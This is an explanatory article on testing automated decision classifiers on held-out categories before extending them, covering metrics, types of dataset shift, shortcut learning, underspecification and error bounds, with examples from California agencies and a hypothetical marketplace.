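# Testing an automated decision system on unfamiliar categories before extending it to new domains

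## The decision to extend a system, and the two tests that inform it

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, a decision about a person, a case or a piece of content. Banks use these systems to stop fraudulent card payments, hospitals use them to identify patients who need a closer look, and online platforms use them to remove forbidden posts. Many are classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into groups. Developers train them on past cases that people have labelled with the right answer.

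A classifier has processed only certain kinds of case, and its operator sooner or later wants to use it on others. Fraudsters may invent a new trick, or a hospital may want to use a tool that detects one disease in scans to detect a second. Extending a system means letting it decide kinds of case it did not decide before. Whoever approves an extension has to judge in advance how well the system will do, but the existing accuracy figures all come from the old kinds. Two tests can help. A direct test runs the system on labelled cases of the new kind. In a held-out category test, which needs no such cases, the developers leave one familiar kind out of training and then measure how well the resulting classifier sorts it.

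### Real systems, and a legal definition

California publishes a list of the automated decision systems that its state agencies use for serious decisions. Section 11546.45.5 of the Government Code, reprinted in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), defines such a system as any computational process, derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or artificial intelligence, that produces a simple output such as a score, a classification or a recommendation. The output must assist or replace human discretion and materially affect people. The definition excludes spam filters, firewalls, calculators and plain databases. A system is "high-risk" if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, such as on someone's access to housing, work, credit or health care.

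A system can still be high-risk if a person signs off on the final decision. In one example from the California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions*, software recommends that the state approve or deny a benefit, and an employee relies on the recommendation. The department classifies that system as high-risk.

The June 2026 edition of the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* is based on a survey of 182 agencies. Four reported high-risk systems, with six in use, one in development and one discontinued. The corrections department runs three, which bear on rehabilitation programmes and parole. The California State University uses one tool that flags possible cheating in remote exams and another that estimates how much of an essay a machine wrote. The employment department screens unemployment claims for fraud, and the cannabis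 regulator is developing a tool that checks whether packaging appeals to children.

The list is probably incomplete, since each agency decides what to report. A year earlier the agencies had reported nothing, although the corrections department had already used one of the listed tools for about a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI*. The statute also requires only a description of the accuracy checks in place, "if any".

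### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers score each case, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the system flags a case. California's prison risk tool, for example, predicts whether a person will be arrested for a felony within three years of release, and sorts people into levels from 1 to 5. People at level 5 cannot join the state's community re-entry programmes and face "High Control" supervision on parole. The unemployment system uses two thresholds to sort claims into high, medium and low risk. The essay detector has one threshold, at 20%. Below that level, the company shows no number and highlights no text, to avoid false accusations, according to Turnitin's *Why is the AI Writing Detection report score showing as \*%?*.

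A hypothetical online marketplace uses a classifier to remove listings that break its rules in six product categories: toys, cosmetics, electronics, clothing, food supplements and furniture. The classifier scores each listing from 0 to 1 and removes those above 0.8. The marketplace now wants to extend it to medicines. First, staff label 10,000 new listings from the existing categories and compare their labels with the classifier's output.

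| Invented figures | Breaks the rules | Follows the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the system | 450 | 95 | 545 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,405 | 9,455 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of violations that the system flags, here 450 of 500, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of non-violating cases that the system flags, here 95 of 9,500, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are violations, here 450 of 545, or about 83%. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system gets right, here almost 99%. But a program that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate on the same invented listings, so accuracy is of little use when violations are rare.

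All of these figures change when the operator changes the threshold. A lower threshold catches more violations but also removes more innocent listings. To judge the scores themselves, analysts often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which Google's *Classification* explains as the chance that a random case that should be flagged gets a higher score than a random one that should not. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The table above covers only one threshold, so it isn't enough to calculate the AUC.

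A classifier can have a high AUC and still produce scores that lead to bad decisions. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would leave the ranking and the AUC of 0.91 unchanged, but even a woman at extreme risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery. The paper concludes that no AUC value is high enough by itself to show that a model is useful. On a new category, a classifier may likewise rank cases well while scoring them all too low. An operator who looked only at the AUC would miss the problem until the threshold let nearly everything through.

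Precision and the false positive rate can give very different impressions of the same system, as a case from California's unemployment office shows. In December 2020 the office hired Pondera, an investigation firm owned by Thomson Reuters, to look for signs of fraud in nearly 10 million claims. *The 2022-23 Budget* (2022), a brief by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, reports that the unemployment office then stopped payment on 1.1 million claims, of which at least 600,000 were legitimate. Precision was therefore about 45% at best. The false positive rate was probably above 6%, since the 600,000 wrong flags fell among fewer than 10 million legitimate claims. Most of the people whose payments stopped had done nothing wrong, even though a 6% false positive rate might sound low. Recall can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many of the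 roughly 9 million claims that the review left alone were fraudulent.

### What changes in an extension

A system can be extended to a new category or, going further, to a new domain. A category is one kind of case that the system handles, such as a product type, a medical condition or a type of harm. A domain is a wider field of use, with its own data, rules and people, and it may contain several categories. Claims from self-employed workers are a category within unemployment insurance, whereas tax fraud would be another domain. For the marketplace, medicines are a new category because the listings have the same format and go through the same site, while vetting applicants for seller loans would be a new domain. The distinction is blurry, though, and medicines are fairly close to being a new domain because they involve a body of law and a kind of expertise that furniture does not.

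In a new domain, the inputs may change. A medicine listing has dosages and ingredient names where a clothing listing has sizes. Sometimes a whole source of information disappears. California normally checked unemployment claims against employers' payroll records, but when the federal government opened the benefit to self-employed workers in 2020, the state had no such records to check and no former employers who could confirm the claims. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state later estimated that 94% of its suspected unemployment fraud, by value, was in that programme. The missing records were only part of the cause, because large back-dated payments also attracted criminals.

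The rule itself may differ in the new domain. Suppose the invented marketplace removes toys that lack a safety mark, but removes medicines when the seller has no pharmacy licence. The classifier has never had to check for a licence, and a listing that breaks the medicine rule could still satisfy the toy rule.

The share of positive cases, meaning cases that should be flagged, also varies a good deal between categories. *LOKI* (2025), a study of how search engines lead people to scam websites, compared the search queries that turned up the most scams in each field. On average, 39% of the results for the worst medical and pharmacy queries were scam sites, against 20% for the worst shopping and fashion queries, according to the study's own classifier. Such a difference changes a system's precision and the number of positive cases it misses, even if its recall and false positive rate stay the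 same. If the marketplace's system keeps its invented recall of 90% and false positive rate of 1%, but only 1% of listings break the rules, then out of 10,000 listings it catches 90 violations and removes 99 innocent listings. Precision falls from 83% to 48%. If 20% of listings break the rules, precision rises to 96%, but the system misses 200 bad listings instead of 50.

An extension may also reach different people. *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (THE Journal, 2023) reported that a Turnitin executive put the essay detector's false positive rate below 1% for documents it rated as more than 20% machine-written, and that the company had checked this figure on 800,000 samples of older writing. This was a vendor's claim about an average. According to the university's entry in California's inventory, outside studies found false positives especially among people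 writing in a second language. A university that extended the detector from native speakers to a language school therefore could not rely on the average.

Finally, errors may cost more or less than before, and the threshold ought to follow the cost. Flagging a case is worthwhile when the probability *p* that it deserves a flag, times the benefit of a right flag, exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm of a wrong one. The break-even threshold is therefore

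*t* = harm / (harm + benefit).

For the ovarian tumour model, Van Calster and colleagues cite a threshold of 10%. It treats advanced surgery on a malignant tumour as nine times as beneficial as needless surgery is harmful, so that surgeons accept up to nine needless operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries, when asked, gave thresholds anywhere from 5% to 40%. The marketplace's invented threshold of 0.8 implies the opposite attitude, that a wrongful removal does four times as much harm as a rightful one does good. That may be fair to someone who sells chairs. For counterfeit heart pills it looks reckless, and a threshold nearer 0.1 would be easier to defend. (The formula only works if the scores are honest probabilities, so that about 10% of the listings with a score of 0.1 really do break the rules. Nobody knows yet whether that holds for medicines.)

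False alarms also cause harm, which operators easily underestimate. Californians whose legitimate claims were frozen in the 2020 review missed weeks of payments before their benefits resumed, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2022).

### The direct test and the held-out category test

In a direct test, people who know the new rule label a set of cases from the target category, the one the operator wants to extend the system to, and the operator compares their labels with the system's output. For the marketplace, pharmacists would label medicine listings. California's cannabis regulator ran a similar test on its packaging analyser, which uses an OpenAI model to assess a product photograph against the regulator's rules. Over several rounds and hundreds of images, staff compared the model's answers with those of human inspectors and found "very comparable results", according to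 the California Department of Technology. This is the right kind of test, but the published entry gives no recall or false positive rate, so an outsider cannot tell whether the analyser tends to miss packages that break the rules or flag ones that comply.

If the labels exist, a direct test is the better evidence because it measures the actual system on the actual category. It also detects changes in the inputs, the rule and the people together, provided the labelled cases resemble future ones.

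The held-out category test works with the source categories, those whose labelled cases the developers used to train or tune the system. The marketplace would train a classifier on five of its six categories, say all but furniture, and test it on furniture. It would then put furniture back, leave out toys, and carry on until it had left out each category once, a procedure known as leave-one-category-out. Written generally, the score for category *C*ᵢ is

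*s*ᵢ = *M*(*f*₋ᵢ, *C*ᵢ),

where *f*₋ᵢ is the classifier trained on every source category except *C*ᵢ, and *M* is whichever measure the operator cares about, such as recall.

Most developers report results from an ordinary split, which tests the system on unseen cases from the same categories as the training cases. The scam-site classifier in *LOKI* reached 98% precision and 96.5% recall on such a test. The researchers repeatedly trained it on four fifths of their websites and tested it on the remaining fifth. Figures like these show that a classifier has done more than memorise its examples, but not how it would do on a type of scam absent from the training set, because it may have relied on features peculiar to the old types. The two methods can give noticeably different results. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) held out whole datasets of malicious instructions to chatbots and measured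 an AUC of 0.912, compared with 0.996 under the ordinary method.

A held-out test is still indirect evidence. The marketplace would have six classifiers, each trained on five categories, and none of them is the one it would use on medicines. Their scores show how well the training method works on a new category, assuming that medicines differ from the six categories about as much as the six differ from one another. That assumption can be badly wrong. If California had run such a test on its older types of unemployment claim, every claim would have come with payroll records, so the results could not have shown how the system would handle claims without them.

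So an operator who wants to add a single category and can get plenty of labels for it should run the direct test and treat the held-out test as an extra. The held-out test matters more when labels are scarce. If the marketplace's pharmacists have found only 30 forbidden medicine listings and the system catches 27 of them (invented figures again), its true recall could plausibly be 80% or 95%, and the results from the other categories help the operator judge which is more likely.

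Testing on unfamiliar categories also matters when new categories appear after launch. *LOKI* notes that scammers change their methods partly in response to detection. When a new scam first appears, there are no labelled examples of it. The system will still score those cases, and its operator can only estimate in advance how well it will do so.

In the last situation, an operator wants standing permission to extend its system, for instance to add product categories as the marketplace grows without seeking approval for each. A direct test on medicines doesn't show how well the system handles pet food or car parts. A regulator considering such a request has to judge categories that nobody has named yet, and the marketplace's only measurements of how its method performs on unfamiliar categories are the six held-out scores.

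## Why a classifier can fail on a category it was not trained on

A score from an ordinary split predicts future performance only if future cases resemble the test cases, and medicine listings may not resemble the marketplace's existing listings. The classifier may fail on medicines for several reasons, and a test that reveals one can miss another.

Some notation helps to keep the reasons apart. Let *x* be everything the classifier receives about a listing, such as the title, photos, price and seller, and let *y* be the right answer: 1 if the listing breaks the rules, 0 if it doesn't. The probability of meeting a given listing together with a given answer splits into factors in two ways:

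*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*) *p*(*x* | *y*).

*p*(*x*) is how common the listing is, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that such a listing breaks the rules. *p*(*y*) is the overall share of violations, and *p*(*x* | *y*) is how common the listing is among violations or among innocent listings. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes three standard kinds of shift, each of which replaces one factor with a new one, *q*, and leaves the factor paired with it unchanged.

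### New inputs

In a covariate shift the inputs change, but the right answer for any given input stays the same:

*p*(*x*) *p*(*y* | *x*) → *q*(*x*) *p*(*y* | *x*).

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision system trained on daytime images and then used at night. Contrast and brightness change, but what counts as a pedestrian does not. Similarly, the marketplace might forbid false health claims in every category. Its classifier was trained on many supplement listings that promise to melt fat overnight, but none that promise complete remission of a stage III cancer. Both claims break the same rule, but the second uses words that were not in the training data.

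Such a change does not always cause errors. Training corrects a classifier only where there are training cases. Elsewhere the classifier extrapolates, and its output may happen to be right. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) reports a simulation in which the classifier had the same mathematical form as the rule that produced the labels. The classifier learned the rule well, and shifting the inputs had only a minor effect on its errors. Real classifiers rarely match the true rule this closely.

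An operator can detect new inputs without any labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, describe a simple way to do it: mix unlabelled cases from the source and the target, and train a second classifier to tell which is which. If it puts a share *e*ₛ of the source cases and a share *e*ₜ of the target cases on the wrong side, the distance between the two sets is

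2 (1 − *e*ₛ − *e*ₜ),

which is 0 if the second classifier can only guess and 2 if it never errs.

A classifier trained to tell medicine listings from others would succeed almost at once, because hardly any other listings mention dosages. But dosages may have no bearing on which listings break the rules, so a large distance between the old and new inputs is a reason to look further and doesn't prove that the system will fail. Testing the system on the new inputs measures how far its performance falls. Testing it on a category held out of training gives a rougher idea, since it shows how far performance falls when the inputs change as much as they do between, say, toys and furniture.

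### A different rule

In a concept shift the same input calls for a different answer:

*p*(*x*) *p*(*y* | *x*) → *p*(*x*) *q*(*y* | *x*).

Suppose a marketplace allows sellers to list opened packs of building blocks but not opened packs of antibiotics. If a classifier has learned from thousands of toy listings that "opened, half the pack left, works fine" is harmless, it will approve an antibiotic listing with the same description. Training it on more toy listings would only make it more confident in this mistake.

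(Strictly speaking, the two inputs differ if the classifier also receives the product category. It then meets a value, "medicine", that never occurred in training, and nothing in its training data indicates which rule belongs to that value. The practical result is much the same.)

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of dataset shift for any system that learns from examples. The new rule for assigning labels comes from outside the learning procedure, and no method can cope with every possible change of rule. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* mentions the extreme case, in which every correct answer is reversed in the target domain. A classifier that was right on 99% of source cases would be right on 1% of target cases, even if the inputs hadn't changed.

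The marketplace can't detect a new rule from unlabelled listings, because the listings may look the same as before, so it needs a direct test. A held-out category test helps only to the extent that the six existing categories have different rules. If they all share one rulebook, the classifier could score well on every held-out category and still fail on medicines. The easiest check, before any test, is for someone to compare the existing rules with the rules for medicines and note which listings would be labelled differently under each.

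### A different share of violations

In a prevalence shift, also called label shift, violations look the way they always did and so do innocent listings, but the proportion between them changes:

*p*(*x* | *y*) *p*(*y*) → *p*(*x* | *y*) *q*(*y*).

Recall depends only on the violations and the false positive rate only on the innocent listings, so only precision changes. If *r* is recall, *f* the false positive rate and *π* the share of listings that break the rules, Bayes' rule gives

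precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

A hypothetical classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate sorts 10,000 listings in each of two categories.

| Invented figures | 20% break the rules | 1% break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 2,000 | 100 |
| Rightly flagged | 1,800 | 90 |
| Wrongly flagged | 400 | 495 |
| Precision | 82% | 15% |

A flag multiplies the odds of a violation by *r*/*f*, here 18. Odds of 1 to 4 become 18 to 4, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 18 to 99. A lower false positive rate raises the multiplier. At the marketplace's invented rate of 1%, the multiplier is 90, which is why precision fell only to 48% in the earlier example.

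*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports on a detector that had a precision of 100% on a pool of data in which every case was positive, and 91% on a pool in which 82% were. On a third pool, in which only 10.5% of cases were positive, its precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% predicted by the formula relating precision to prevalence. Someone who treated precision as a fixed property of the detector would have expected 95.5%, the average of the first two results. The detector was poor, with a false positive rate of 36%, but the first pool could not have shown this because it contained no negative cases for the detector to flag by mistake.

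The scores also become inaccurate when the rate of violations changes. If 5% of the marketplace's existing listings break the rules and 20% of medicines do (both figures are invented), the odds of a violation should be 4.75 times what the score implies for every medicine listing. A medicine listing scored at 0.5 then has a probability of about 0.83 of breaking the rules. The marketplace removes listings that score above 0.8, so this one stays up when it should be removed. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns software for finding early signs of cancer in the gullet, says that when prevalence changes, a developer must revisit the calibration of the scores, the rule that turns scores into decisions, and the assessment of performance.

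To detect a prevalence shift, the marketplace can label a random sample of medicine listings and count the violations. The sample has to be random because if pharmacists build a test set by searching for suspicious listings, violations will be far too common in it and the precision will look far too high.

The formula also holds only if nothing else has changed. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that other researchers have criticised pure covariate shift and pure label shift as insufficient for common tasks. Extending the system to medicines would probably change the inputs, the rule and the share of violations all at once, in which case recall and the false positive rate would change too.

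### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers put the shapes in other places, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify the pictures by position instead of shape.

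A rule based on shape would have fitted those training pictures, but so would one based on position or, because the moons were smaller, one based on the number of white pixels. Nothing in the data favoured shape, although people assume it is what counts.

The same thing happens with real data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could guess reasonably well from that hospital's usual pneumonia rate. It did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals it hadn't seen. The researchers also warn that larger datasets usually still contain many shortcuts.

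Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that randomly dividing one dataset can leave the same artefact in both the training and test parts. A classifier that uses the artefact as a shortcut then passes the test. This may be harmless within the old categories, where the artefact does predict the answer, but it can cause errors when the classifier is extended to categories where it doesn't.

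Suppose that most of the marketplace's forbidden toys and electronics came from one wholesaler, who photographed everything against a grey background. The classifier may have learned to flag grey backgrounds. If the wholesaler never sold furniture, a held-out test on furniture would reveal the problem through a sharp drop in recall. Such shortcuts may explain part of the drop that Fomin measured on malicious instructions to chatbots. Now suppose that forbidden listings in all six categories tend to come from new seller accounts. The classifier could rely on account age and pass every held-out test. It would then fail on medicines if counterfeiters there use old, respectable accounts, and only a direct test on medicines would reveal the failure.

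If the marketplace suspects that the classifier relies on a particular feature, it can change that feature alone and see whether the score changes. For example, staff could paste the same product onto a white background and a grey one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a contrastive evaluation. It needs few new labels, because a change of background shouldn't affect whether the listing breaks the rules, but it can't find a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

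### Models that agree in testing and differ afterwards

Some shortcuts are almost inevitable given the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks carried information about the diagnosis, so any classifier that did as well as possible on those images had to use them. Retraining the classifier on the same images would produce the same defect.

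The paper's main subject is a less predictable problem, underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on an ordinary split but behave differently elsewhere. Most training starts from random numbers determined by a "seed", which developers usually choose arbitrarily. The seed might determine whether a classifier relies on the photo or the text if the training data don't.

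In one experiment, researchers trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. On ordinary photographs, the 50 versions had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. When the photographs were heavily pixelated, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. All 50 versions therefore did badly, and the seed accounted for only a small part of the loss. A version's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on pixelated ones, so choosing the version with the best ordinary score would not have helped much.

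A second experiment comes closer to extending a system to a new domain. The researchers trained ten versions of a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUC varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test set. Some of the extra variation could be chance, since there were only 287 images from the new camera against 3,712 in the standard set, but the difference was still statistically significant in a test that allowed for the sample sizes (*p* = 0.007). When the researchers compared the scores of two versions with the true rates of disease, the two were almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar cameras but differed markedly on the new one.

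The seed can also determine how much a classifier relies on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a program that rates how similar two sentences are. The versions' ratings all correlated about equally well with human ratings, at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured how strongly each version associated particular jobs with women or men. The correlation between these associations and actual employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some versions relied on gender stereotypes much more than others.

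The marketplace can check for underspecification by repeating a held-out category test with several seeds. If five versions have the same recall on an ordinary split but range from 60% to 90% on furniture (invented figures), no single result shows how well the training method works on furniture. The classifier that goes live is only one of the possible versions, so a direct test should use that exact classifier, not a retrained copy.

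### A bound on the error

Several of these causes fit into a single inequality, which Ben-David and colleagues proved. For a classifier *h*,

*ε*ₜ(*h*) ≤ *ε*ₛ(*h*) + ½*d* + *λ*.

The left side is the target error, meaning the share of target cases that *h* gets wrong, and *ε*ₛ(*h*) is the share of source cases that it gets wrong. The distance between the two domains' inputs is *d*. The last term, *λ*, is the error of the best joint classifier: of all classifiers of the type in use, it takes the one whose source error and target error have the smallest sum, and *λ* is that sum. (The full version has one more term for sampling error, which shrinks as the operator collects more unlabelled cases.)

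The proof compares how often two classifiers disagree on source cases with how often they disagree on target cases. Half of *d* is the largest possible gap between those two rates for any pair of classifiers. Let *h*\* be the best joint classifier.

1. The target error of *h* is at most the target error of *h*\* plus the rate at which *h* and *h*\* disagree on target cases.
2. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on source cases plus ½*d*.
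3. On source cases they can't disagree more often than the sum of their two source errors, because one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree.

The total is the source error of *h*, plus half the distance, plus *λ*, the sum of the two errors of *h*\*. For example, if the source error were 1%, half the distance were 10% and *λ* were 2%, the classifier would get at most 13% of medicine listings wrong.

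The marketplace could measure the first term from its existing labels and approximate the second from unlabelled medicine listings, but it can't estimate *λ* without labelled medicines. Suppose medicine listings looked exactly like supplement listings, so that *d* was zero, but the medicine rule reversed the right answer for 30% of them. Any classifier would be wrong about each of those listings in one category or the other, so *λ* would be at least 30%. If the medicine rule instead changed nothing, the marketplace would still have the same labelled supplements and unlabelled medicines, so no calculation on those data could tell the two situations apart.

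Ben-David and colleagues make a similar point about their own method, noting that anyone with enough target labels to estimate *λ* would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiment, they assumed that *λ* was small and left it out.

In that experiment, a classifier had to sort Amazon reviews of clothing, books, DVDs, kitchen goods and electronics into favourable and unfavourable. The assumption was reasonable there, because what counts as favourable does not depend much on the product. With clothing as the target, training on more distant products led to more errors, as the theory predicts. But the bound's numerical value was useless, because for books and DVDs the distance term alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss. The measured distance can also be too low, since finding the true value of *d* takes an impractical amount of computing, so the bound an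 operator calculates is not a guaranteed maximum.

Later theorists replaced *λ* with a direct comparison of the two rules, averaged over the inputs. Chen and Xia show that this comparison has no definite value when the target contains inputs that never occur in the source. No toy listing offers 500 milligrams of an antibiotic, so the toy data can't settle what the toy rule would make of one. Their own bound pairs each source case with nearby target cases and compares the labels within the pairs:

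target error ≤ source error + *a* × (shift in inputs) + *b* × (shift in labels between paired cases),

where *a* and *b* depend on how sharply the classifier's output and the measure of error respond to small changes. An operator can estimate every term, but the last one still takes labelled target cases.

Chen and Xia applied this to data from a public contest in which thousands of people tried, with little success, to predict the heat stability of enzymes from unfamiliar families. They trained a model on 60 families and tested it on each of the other 120. They found a large shift in labels, which a comparison of the inputs alone would have missed, and concluded that it was the main cause of the failure. They trained on the 60 easiest families, which probably widened the gap between the training and test families.

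### Failure without warning

A classifier returns a score for any listing, even one unlike anything in its training data. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that accuracy can fall from 95% to 80% without any error signal until someone supplies the right answers, which typically doesn't happen in real time in live safety systems. Periodic checks may find the problem only after days or weeks. Sellers may appeal when their lawful listings are removed, but nobody appeals when a counterfeit medicine stays on sale, so complaints help reveal only the first kind of error.

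*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an unreliable classifier can still give confident scores. Many safety classifiers work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. The researchers took 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and trained a simple classifier on the embeddings of 7,000. They then altered the embeddings of 2,000 test comments to imitate what might happen when a developer updates the language model but keeps the old classifier.

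The AUC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, no better than chance, and accuracy fell to 51.7%. But the classifier's average confidence, the probability it assigned to its chosen answer, fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. Someone who monitored only the average confidence could easily have concluded that the classifier was performing just slightly worse than before.

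This kind of classifier multiplies the numbers in the embedding by learned weights and adds up the results. A total far above zero becomes a probability near 1, and a total far below zero becomes a probability near 0. The disturbance often moved the total to the wrong side of zero, but it didn't systematically bring it closer to zero. Because confidence depended on the total's distance from zero, the classifier could be as confident in a wrong answer as in a right one.

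This study changed how the comments were represented but kept the same comments and definition of toxicity, so its figures don't measure how much a classifier's performance drops on a new category of content. The mechanism could still matter when a classifier is extended to a new domain, because a medicine listing may also fall far from the dividing line and get a confident score without any similar training case to justify it.

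The size of the disturbance is also in doubt. The paper describes it as a turn of about one degree, but its formula for random noise implies roughly 31 degrees. The formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 numbers, which shifts an embedding of length 1 by about 0.6. If the experiment followed that formula, it showed that a large disturbance breaks the classifier, which is less surprising. The researchers acknowledge that real updates may behave differently and that they don't know how large the changes usually are. Either way, their advice that developers rerun a labelled test whenever the underlying model changes still holds.

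Some methods try to estimate accuracy from the scores alone. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) presents one of them, MOVAL, and describes its limits. MOVAL is comparatively robust when only the proportions of the classes change. It can't guarantee that scores that were accurate probabilities in the old domain are still accurate in the new one, and the paper recommends manual review or more labels when estimated performance falls below the acceptable level. The problem is worse when the rule changes. If medicine listings looked just like supplement listings but followed a different rule, the classifier would give them the same scores, so any estimate based on those scores alone would not change, even if the classifier became less accurate.

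## Designing and running the held-out category test

A classifier can fail on a new category without warning, so an operator needs to test it on labelled cases. The result of a held-out category test depends on several choices, such as where one category ends and the next begins. A careless choice usually makes the classifier look better than it is. The operator should therefore make these choices in order and write them down before anyone sees a score.

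### Writing down the claim

The marketplace could state its claim as "If the training data contain no listing from a product category, the classifier still removes at least 80% of that category's forbidden listings and at most 2% of its lawful ones, without human review." (These limits are invented.) Unlike "the classifier generalises well", this claim is specific enough for a result to refute. It specifies the decision, the categories, a minimum recall and a maximum false positive rate, and it has to hold in every category, not just on average.

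The limits should depend on the consequences of errors. If sellers post 50,000 lawful medicine listings a month (also invented), a false positive rate of 2% means 1,000 wrongful removals a month, and the marketplace would need to check whether its staff could handle the appeals. If the classifier only sent listings to a human reviewer instead of removing them, a rate of 5% might be fine.

Each held-out category needs both forbidden and lawful cases, because recall means little without a limit on false positives. Fomin tried an existing detector of malicious instructions that caught 99.8% of harmful requests but also flagged 82.4% of innocent ones. Of the 17 datasets in Fomin's main test, six contained only malicious text and five only innocent text, so only the remaining six could be used to measure both recall and false positives.

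### Drawing the category boundaries

The marketplace's six categories come from its shop menu, which nobody designed for testing. The marketplace could split food supplements into vitamins, protein powders and slimming pills. If it left out only slimming pills, the classifier would still train on vitamins with similar health claims, often from the same sellers. If it instead merged supplements and cosmetics into one group of products for the body and left that out, the training data would lose nearly every health claim. Recall might be 88% on slimming pills, 62% on supplements and 50% on the merged group (invented figures), even though the listings and the training method are the same.

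Fomin tested a classifier on two collections of plainly harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. When he left one collection at a time out of training, the classifier caught 71.1% of the held-out requests. When he left out both together, it caught 44.6%. The classifier uses a language model's internal numbers, which are similar for the two collections, so training on one helped it catch requests from the other.

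Holding out a broader group doesn't always lower the score much. For jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a chatbot to break its rules, accuracy fell only from 70.8% to 69.8%. On one collection of emails with hidden instructions, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when Fomin also left out the two other collections of hidden instructions. He suggests those two had been confusing the classifier.

The taxonomy should suit the target category, so that a held-out category differs from the rest about as much as the target differs from all the source categories. A marketplace that already sells dining chairs and wants to add garden chairs should draw fine boundaries. If it wants to add medicines, the new laws and new sellers are a reason to draw coarse ones, although this leaves fewer categories to test. If there is time, the marketplace should run the test with both, since the difference in results shows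 how much the classifier depends on having trained on similar categories.

Some listings fit two categories. A collagen drink may appear under both supplements and cosmetics. The simplest rule is to drop such listings from training whenever either category is held out.

### Choosing what to leave out

Developers can leave out a category, a dataset, a domain or everything that arrived after a certain date.

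| Scheme | What stays out of training | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-category-out | One category, whatever its source | A new category in the same domain | Sellers and sources shared with other categories stay in training |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | Everything that one team or supplier collected | Cases from a new source or in a new format | Another dataset may cover the same category |
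| Leave-one-domain-out | A whole field of use | A new domain | The operator needs labelled cases from several domains |
| Order of arrival | Every category that arrived later | Standing permission to add categories | The first rounds have little training data |

For medicines, the marketplace should start with leave-one-category-out testing. *LOKI* used the same scheme for a model that predicts how many scam sites a search query will turn up. The model was trained on queries from four fields, such as shopping and cryptocurrency, and tested on a fifth.

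Fomin prefers to hold out datasets rather than categories, because results differed more within his categories than between them. His classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, though both consist of harmful requests. He concludes that formatting and style matter a good deal alongside the type of attack. Holding out datasets is therefore a good second check, especially if the marketplace bought some of its labelled listings from outside suppliers. But holding out datasets alone would not have revealed the fall to 44.6%, because one collection of harmful requests always stayed in training.

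Testing categories in the order they arrived comes closest to the decisions an operator really faces. Suppose the marketplace opened with toys and clothing, then added furniture, electronics, cosmetics and supplements. Its developers would train on the first two and test on furniture, then add furniture to the training data and test on electronics, and so on. Each of the four results shows how an extension would have gone with the data available at the time. The early results are probably too pessimistic about medicines, because the marketplace now has six categories to train on instead of two.

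### Near and far categories

A classifier that works well on unfamiliar furniture may still fail on unfamiliar medicines if furniture is more similar to the training categories. The operator should therefore rate each held-out category by how much it differs from the training categories.

In *Not All Splits Are Equal*, Fircă, Bărbălau and colleagues (2025) deliberately varied this distance. They used several image models to turn photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, such as cups and chairs, into embeddings. They then trained simple classifiers on some objects to recognise 211 attributes, such as having four legs, and tested them on others.

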